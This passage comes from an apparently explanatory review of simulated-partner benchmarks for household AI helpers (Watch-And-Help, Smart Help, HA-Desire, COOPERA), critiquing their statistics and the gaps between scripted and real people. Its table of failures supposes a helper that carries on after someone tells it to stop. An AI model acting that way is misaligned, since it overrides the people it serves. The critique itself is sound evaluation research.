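The averages are very uncertain because there were only four tasks. The 95% intervals are roughly 0% to 40% for MindZero, 3% to 44% for Gemini-3-Flash and −26% to 31% for Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they divided the tasks and helpers among the 12 people. If each person did each task once, each step count in the table comes from only about three runs.

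MindZero beat the untrained Qwen3-4B on every task, so the benefit of training is clearer than it looks from these wide intervals. The average lead was 17.1 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 31 points). Comparing the helpers on the same tasks removes much of the variation caused by some tasks being easier to help with.

The comparison between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash has the same problem as the 2021 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report no significant difference (p = .24) and describe the two as comparable. That p-value matches a one-sided test on the four task averages, but a two-sided test gives about .49. Gemini-3-Flash was 3.7 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 11 points behind MindZero to 19 points ahead. A 19-point lead would be nearly as large as MindZero's speedup.

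The average speedups with real people were close to those with the scripted partner, which were 2.3% for Qwen3-4B, 19.1% for MindZero and 17.7% for Gemini-3-Flash. This is encouraging, but the scripted results come from 16 episodes and the human results from four tasks. The paper doesn't report the speedups with the scripted partner on those four tasks alone. The speedups varied so much from task to task that such a close match must be partly luck.

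### Is the order of the helpers enough?

The abstract of Puig's doctoral thesis, in MIT CSAIL's *Thesis Defense*, makes a more modest claim than the 2021 paper. It calls results with simulated people "indicative" of how helpers perform with real ones. A researcher choosing between two helpers only needs to know which is better, so these results can be useful even if the scripted partner doesn't match people exactly.

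The evidence for this is stronger because the order of the three helpers was the same in 2021 and 2023. The order also depends less than the speedup on how people perform alone, because an unusually slow solo run raises every helper's speedup on that task.

Still, both trials included a helper with a random goal, which anyone would expect to do badly. If that helper always comes last, only two orders are possible, and the other two helpers would finish in the same order in both trials 25% of the time by chance.

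The two strong helpers in the 2026 trial, MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash, changed order when people replaced the scripted partner. MindZero went from 1.4 points ahead to 3.7 points behind. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, so the change doesn't show that testing with the scripted partner ranks helpers wrongly. It does suggest that the scripted partner is more useful for rejecting bad helpers than for choosing between two good ones.

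### Other trials with people

In Communicative Watch-And-Help, people could also exchange messages with the helper. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* reports 80 trials with eight people on ten tasks. People trusted the language-model helper more, and worked with it more effectively, when it communicated in natural language. A person who can type "leave the glass on the table" may not need to work around the helper. But the partners shared the goal from the start, so the trials don't show whether messages would resolve a conflict over goals.

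None of the Watch-And-Help trials had a person as the helper, so they can't show how much time a competent human helper would have saved. *PARTNR* (2024), another test of household tasks in a simulator, compared people working alone, with another person, and with a robot guided by a language model. Pairs of people did better than individuals. By contrast, two AI agents that planned separately needed 1.3 times as many steps as one agent, because each kept poor track of what the other was doing.

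Newer tests use language models to play the person, so it is again unclear how comparable their results are to those with real people. In *InteractiveWorld*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that their simulated person completed every task with an ideal assistant and none without help. This shows that success depends on the assistant, but not that the simulated person behaves like a real one. The simulated person is also instructed to follow the assistant's guidance rather than its own intentions, so it has less reason to work around a mistaken assistant the way people did in 2021.

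*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) has a larger study, in which 45 people play a cooking game. Each person plays four episodes alone and then nine with assistants labelled A, B and C, and ranks the assistants after each of three rounds. The researchers measure how much people's skill improves by comparing their first and last solo episodes. People who are still learning the controls get faster with practice, which could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of a good assistant.

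## What does the scripted partner hide?

The scripted partner plans the same way as the best helpers, has one goal from start to finish and has no preferences about how it gets help. Each simplification hides a kind of failure. A helper can score well because it suits one particular program, and the score doesn't measure how it would treat someone who gets distracted, says no or would rather lay the table alone.

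### A helper that knows its partner's planner

Puig and colleagues built their strongest helper from the partner's planner, so the two programs share assumptions that two people might not. Both represent a chore as a set of objects and destinations, and both fetch the objects in whichever order looks quickest. When given the true goal, the helper also had access to the partner's plan, which it wouldn't have when helping a person.

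The overlap matters more in Online Watch-And-Help, where the helper uses the planner to interpret what it sees. The helper in *NOPA* predicts its partner's next 15 steps under each possible goal by running the same planner that controls the partner. Inverse planning always needs a model of how the person acts, and in this test the model is nearly right by construction. It can differ from the partner only through random draws in the search and adjustable settings such as the number of simulations.

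With a real person, the helper could misjudge both the goal and how people pursue goals. The scripted test measures only errors about the goal, and the 2023 trial with people was too small to settle whether the helper misjudges how people pursue them.

### When the phone rings

The NOPA helper drops every goal whose predicted plan doesn't include the action it has just seen. If someone setting the kitchen table goes to answer a phone in the living room, the helper drops the true goal, because walking to the living room isn't part of setting the kitchen table.

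If none of the 20 proposed goals predicted the walk, all of them are discarded and the network proposes 20 more. The network compares the home with its starting state, so if two forks are already on the table, it will probably propose the true goal again immediately, and the detour will do little harm.

It does more harm if a wrong goal happens to fit. Suppose the person has only crossed the kitchen so far. In 19 of the 20 proposals, they are setting the table. In the other, they are getting snacks, starting with the remote control in the living room. The walk rules out the first 19, so the helper becomes certain that the person wants snacks. It may be carrying chips to the coffee table before it gets new proposals.

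A softer rule would handle this better. Suppose the helper allows a 2% chance that someone setting the table would walk to the living room for some unrelated reason, against 40% for someone getting snacks. The probability of table-setting then falls from 95% to 49%:

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40) ≈ 0.49

If the person comes back and picks up a fork, and the two likelihoods are now reversed, the probability returns to 95%.

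The 2% allows for everything that the helper's model of people leaves out. The helper hardly needs it with the scripted partner. A strict helper may even score better there, because it discards wrong goals sooner.

Mistakes cause a different problem. If someone absent-mindedly puts the salmon in a cupboard, the network receives this in the same way as a change the person intended. It trained only on a partner that worked efficiently towards its goal, so it could not learn that people misplace things.

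People also change their minds. *NOPA*'s formal definition of the problem includes a rule for how the partner's goal may change from one step to the next, but the researchers drew one goal for each episode and kept it. Suppose someone lays two plates on the kitchen table, then decides to eat on the sofa and picks the plates up again. The 2023 helper would probably drop its old goals and follow. The 2021 helper would keep the goal from the demonstration and might carry the plates back. Tests with a partner that never changes its mind can't reveal this important difference between the two designs.

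### What else the script leaves out

The same planner controls every scripted partner in VirtualHome-Social, though the characters differ in appearance. Puig and colleagues drew the avatars at random from a diverse set to reduce bias.

| Missing from the script | A failure that the test can't show |
| --- | --- |
| Changing goals | The helper sets the kitchen table for someone who has moved to the sofa |
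| Mistakes | The helper puts the rest of the salmon in the cupboard too |
| Habits | The helper has to learn every morning where the mugs go |
| Speech | The helper asks too many questions or misunderstands a hint |
| Objections | The helper carries on after someone tells it to stop |
| Fatigue | The helper leaves the heavy things to someone who is worn out |
| Discomfort | The helper stands too close or reaches past someone |
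| A wish to do some things oneself | The helper finishes a job that someone was enjoying |

The simulator could already support some of these. For example, an agent's observations can include messages from another agent, but Puig and colleagues left direct communication to future work.

Measuring whether a helper can learn its partner's habits would require a bigger change to the test. The partner starts every episode without knowing where anything is, and the simulator shuffles the objects. One episode therefore contains nothing useful for the next, and a helper loses no points for forgetting it.

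The partner also does not tire. It covers one metre per step at step 250, as it did at step 1. If fetching a coffee pot and fetching a fork take trips of the same length, the score is the same whichever one the helper leaves to its partner.

Some differences between the scripted partner and a real person make helpers look worse than they are. A person can quickly correct a helper's wrong goal by saying "not that one", while the scripted partner just puts back the glass the helper moved. People in the 2021 trial also got more done with a helper that had the wrong goal than the scripted partner did.

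### Only the final arrangement counts

The goals can't express how someone wants to be helped, so adding moods and habits to the partner wouldn't be enough. Suppose two episodes both end at step 80 with two plates and a wine glass on the table, and so both earn a reward of 0.68. In one, the helper brings the plates while its partner finds the glass. In the other, the helper gets to everything first, and its partner spends all 80 steps going to cupboards that are already empty.

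Two of the 30 conditions concern the partner's body (holding a book and sitting on the sofa), but they too describe only the final state. Rules such as "once I've put a glass down, leave it there" and "ask before you open the bedroom wardrobe" are about a sequence of events, so the test would have to check the whole episode to score them.

A goal defined as a list of plates and forks also can't include a person's wish to lay the table themselves, which may be what matters most to someone relearning to cook after a stroke.

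### The case for a scripted partner

A program can do the same chore thousands of times. Testing one helper on one test set takes 500 episodes, whereas the 2021 study with people had only 90 trials for three helpers.

The public code trains the hybrid helper in stages of 100,000 episodes, or up to 25 million steps. The simulator runs ten actions per second in each process, and Puig and colleagues used ten processes in parallel, so simulating one stage takes at most about three days. A person who chose an action every two seconds would need up to 19 months without a break to complete the same stage.

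A scripted partner also has an exact, known goal, so the 5,303 extra demonstrations in the 2021 test came with correct labels and no extra labeling work. People often can't say in advance exactly how many forks they will want. The scripted partner doesn't improve with practice or learn one helper's habits before working with the next, which makes a difference between two helpers easier to interpret.

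Safety is another reason to simulate the person. A helper that learns by trial and error at first acts more or less at random, which could hurt someone near a hot stove. *NOPA* presents its test as a complement to laboratory studies with robots, because the test is reproducible and can be run at scale.

These are good reasons to test with a program, but it doesn't have to be this one. Researchers could write a partner that forgets a fork, switches tables at step 30 or refuses help with the glasses, and still run it 500 times. Shen and colleagues did a simple version of this by making their partner take a random action 20% of the time.

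Varying the planner's settings would also directly test the shared-planner problem. The helper could predict its partner using a different number of simulations and a different rollout length than the partner uses. If the speedup fell sharply, much of the original score would have come from the helper's access to the partner's planner.

### Smart Help: a partner who can't do everything

Three later projects replaced the capable, silent partner with a more humanlike one. *Smart Help* (2024) limits what the partner can do, HA-Desire gives the partner preferences and has it talk, and COOPERA simulates people whose plans change through the day.

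In *Smart Help*, six numbers between 0 and 1 describe how high the partner can reach, how much it can lift, and how well it can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. An action beyond the partner's ability fails. In one example, the partner takes a potato to the microwave but can't open the door. The best helper opens the door and leaves the rest to its partner.

Cao and colleagues represent the partner's feelings with a fixed penalty. The helper earns 20 points for completing one of the partner's goals but loses 30 if the partner could have done it alone, so unwanted help lowers its score by 10 points.

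They also introduced a measure called helping necessity, meant to show how much of the help the partner really needed. These are some of their results:

| Helper | Tasks completed | Helping necessity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner modelled on Watch-And-Help, with the true goal | 59.3% | 0.610 |
| Trained helper, penalty added late in training | 48.3% | 0.498 |
| Trained helper, same training without the penalty | 48.8% | 0.455 |
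| GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 0.382 |
| Trained helper, penalty from the start | 18.1% | 0.193 |

Adding the penalty late in training raised helping necessity a little and hardly affected the number of completed tasks. When the penalty applied from the start, the helper completed far fewer tasks, probably because it learned to avoid helping before it could tell what its partner could do.

Helping necessity is hard to interpret. Under the published formula, each completed task contributes at most 1 and each failed task contributes 0, so the measure can't exceed the share of tasks completed. It does in four of the five rows, all except the trained helper without the penalty, so the researchers must have calculated it some other way.

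The test also leaves out the people who most need a helper to hold back. Cao and colleagues excluded seven combinations of task and ability because the partner could have finished those tasks alone.

The partner still follows an expert plan based on complete information, and its abilities don't change during a task, so it never tires. The penalty is based on the assumption that people want to do every job they can, and mind help equally with all of them. A tired parent who can load the dishwasher might be glad if someone else did it. The paper's results all come from simulated partners, so they don't show whether the penalty matches how people feel.

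### HA-Desire: a partner who drops hints

*From Strangers to Assistants* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, introduced HA-Desire, a test in VirtualHome in which a language model plays the user. A later version, *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Proactive Embodied Human–Agent Interaction* (2026), appeared at ACL, a leading language technology conference.

In the 2025 version, GPT-4o plays a user with five randomly chosen traits. For an afternoon snack, the traits are hunger, thirst, and fondness for sweet things, fruit and alcohol, each at one of three levels. GPT-4o picks two or four items that suit the traits from a list of ten. The helper knows the list and the number of items, but has to ask questions to find out which ones the user wants. The user answers with hints, such as wanting something sweet and crunchy, and confirms correct guesses.

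The researchers' helper uses a method called FAMER, short for Fast Adaptation via Mental Reasoning:

1. It records the items that the user has confirmed.
2. It infers the user's traits and likely wishes from the conversation and from earlier episodes.
3. It ignores actions that have nothing to do with those wishes.
4. Before asking a question, it reviews what it already knows, so that it asks only about what is missing.
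5. It remembers where it has seen useful objects, such as juice in the fridge.

Each correct item earns 1/N points, where N is the number of items the user wants, and each wrong item loses half that amount. FAMER got the maximum score of 1 in nearly every episode. A planner adapted from Watch-And-Help was among the two weakest helpers, but neither of these two could talk to the user, so the comparison partly reflects the value of being able to ask.

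GPT-4o also runs the FAMER helper, so the shared-planner problem returns in another form. In one episode, the user asks for something crunchy or refreshing, meaning chips and juice. A competing helper brings an apple, which Wang and colleagues count as a misunderstanding. But an apple is both crunchy and refreshing, and plenty of people making that request would have meant one. A helper may do well by making the same associations as the model that wrote the hint. The 2026 version includes tests with different language models, but these address the problem only where the helper and the user run on different models.

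The user does no housework, so the helper can't block a doorway or take a fork the user was about to fetch. The user's traits stay the same for all three episodes. The user becomes less willing to talk, but the prompt ties this to the number of episodes, not the number of questions the helper has asked. The 2025 paper has no study with people, so it doesn't show whether real users give hints like these.

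### COOPERA: a partner with habits

*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Watch-And-Help's first author, Xavier Puig, simulates people over several days. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays a person with a written profile and scores for five personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. Every hour from 9 am to 9 pm, the person forms an intention, such as cleaning the living room, and divides it into three or five tasks. The robot watches the first task and must work out how to help with the others. In the evening, the person tells the robot which of its suggestions were useful and why.

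This adds habits, changing goals and a mild form of objection. However, the researchers clear the person's record of intentions and tasks every morning to make the days more varied, so only the profile carries over.

The person also always has a use for the robot. One prompt has the model divide its intention into tasks "for collaboration with a robot", which will provide the objects. The person can reject a particular suggestion in the evening but can't choose to spend the morning without help.

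Ma and colleagues did more than the other two projects to compare their simulated people with real ones. In two studies with 25 participants each, people matched simulated days to the right profile 76.4% of the time when choosing from three options, and matched a set of days to trait descriptions with 71.2% accuracy. The simulated people therefore differ from one another in recognisable ways, but they may not resemble real people.

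In another check, six people described their personalities and recorded their intentions in diaries for five days, and the language model generated intentions from the descriptions. The generated and real intentions scored 0.810 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.554 when the model had no description and 0.523 for mismatched pairs. The researchers removed the times of day before comparing the texts, so the score doesn't show whether the model placed activities such as exercising or cooking at the right hour.

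The robot then helped with the tasks from the diaries, and in a separate trial six people took the simulated person's place. The table gives the robot's success rate on the last day, based on how well its help matched the person's tasks:

| Who the robot helped | One person, one home | One person, five homes | Three people, one home | Three people, three homes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated people | 0.505 | 0.465 | 0.439 | 0.344 |
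| People's diaries | 0.498 | 0.471 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| People taking part live | 0.488 | 0.467 | 0.431 | 0.349 |
| Simulated people, robot with a different model | 0.487 | 0.424 | 0.362 | 0.310 |

The first three rows are close, but the real people had limited influence on the results. A language model turned the diary entries into tasks. The live participants typed their answers in a short session and told Ma and colleagues that they had recalled their usual week instead of deciding hour by hour. That made them more predictable than people at home would be.

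The last row is relevant to the shared-model problem. The robot normally uses a model from the same Llama family as the simulated person. When it used a smaller model from another family, its success rate fell in all four settings, by up to 0.077. Some of the fall may be due to the model's smaller size rather than the change of family.

Eight people also judged a sample of the robot's suggestions, and their scores differed from the automatic ones by about 0.1 on average. They judged whether the help was relevant, but not whether they would want a robot helping them throughout the day.

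### Is a language model closer to a person than a planner is?

A language model can hint, complain and change its plans, which the 2021 planner can't, but its behaviour still depends on the researchers' prompt. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a study of conversational agents, the tasks came with instructions for a simulated user, such as being mysterious and not revealing much. The researchers removed these instructions when they gave the tasks to real people, because people bring their own behaviour. The user in HA-Desire is reluctant because it was prompted to be, whereas a real person might lose patience at the third question or enjoy the conversation.

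*Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes language models as unreliable stand-ins for human users in tests of agents. It studied conversations, so it doesn't show how large the problem is in household tasks.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August collected 550 conversations with people and almost 19,000 human judgments to test whether models could pick out facts about a user, recognise which ones mattered for a new request, and use them in a reply. The human data revealed weaknesses at all three stages. The helpers in HA-Desire and COOPERA also have to learn a person's preferences and apply them, so good results with simulated users may hide similar weaknesses.
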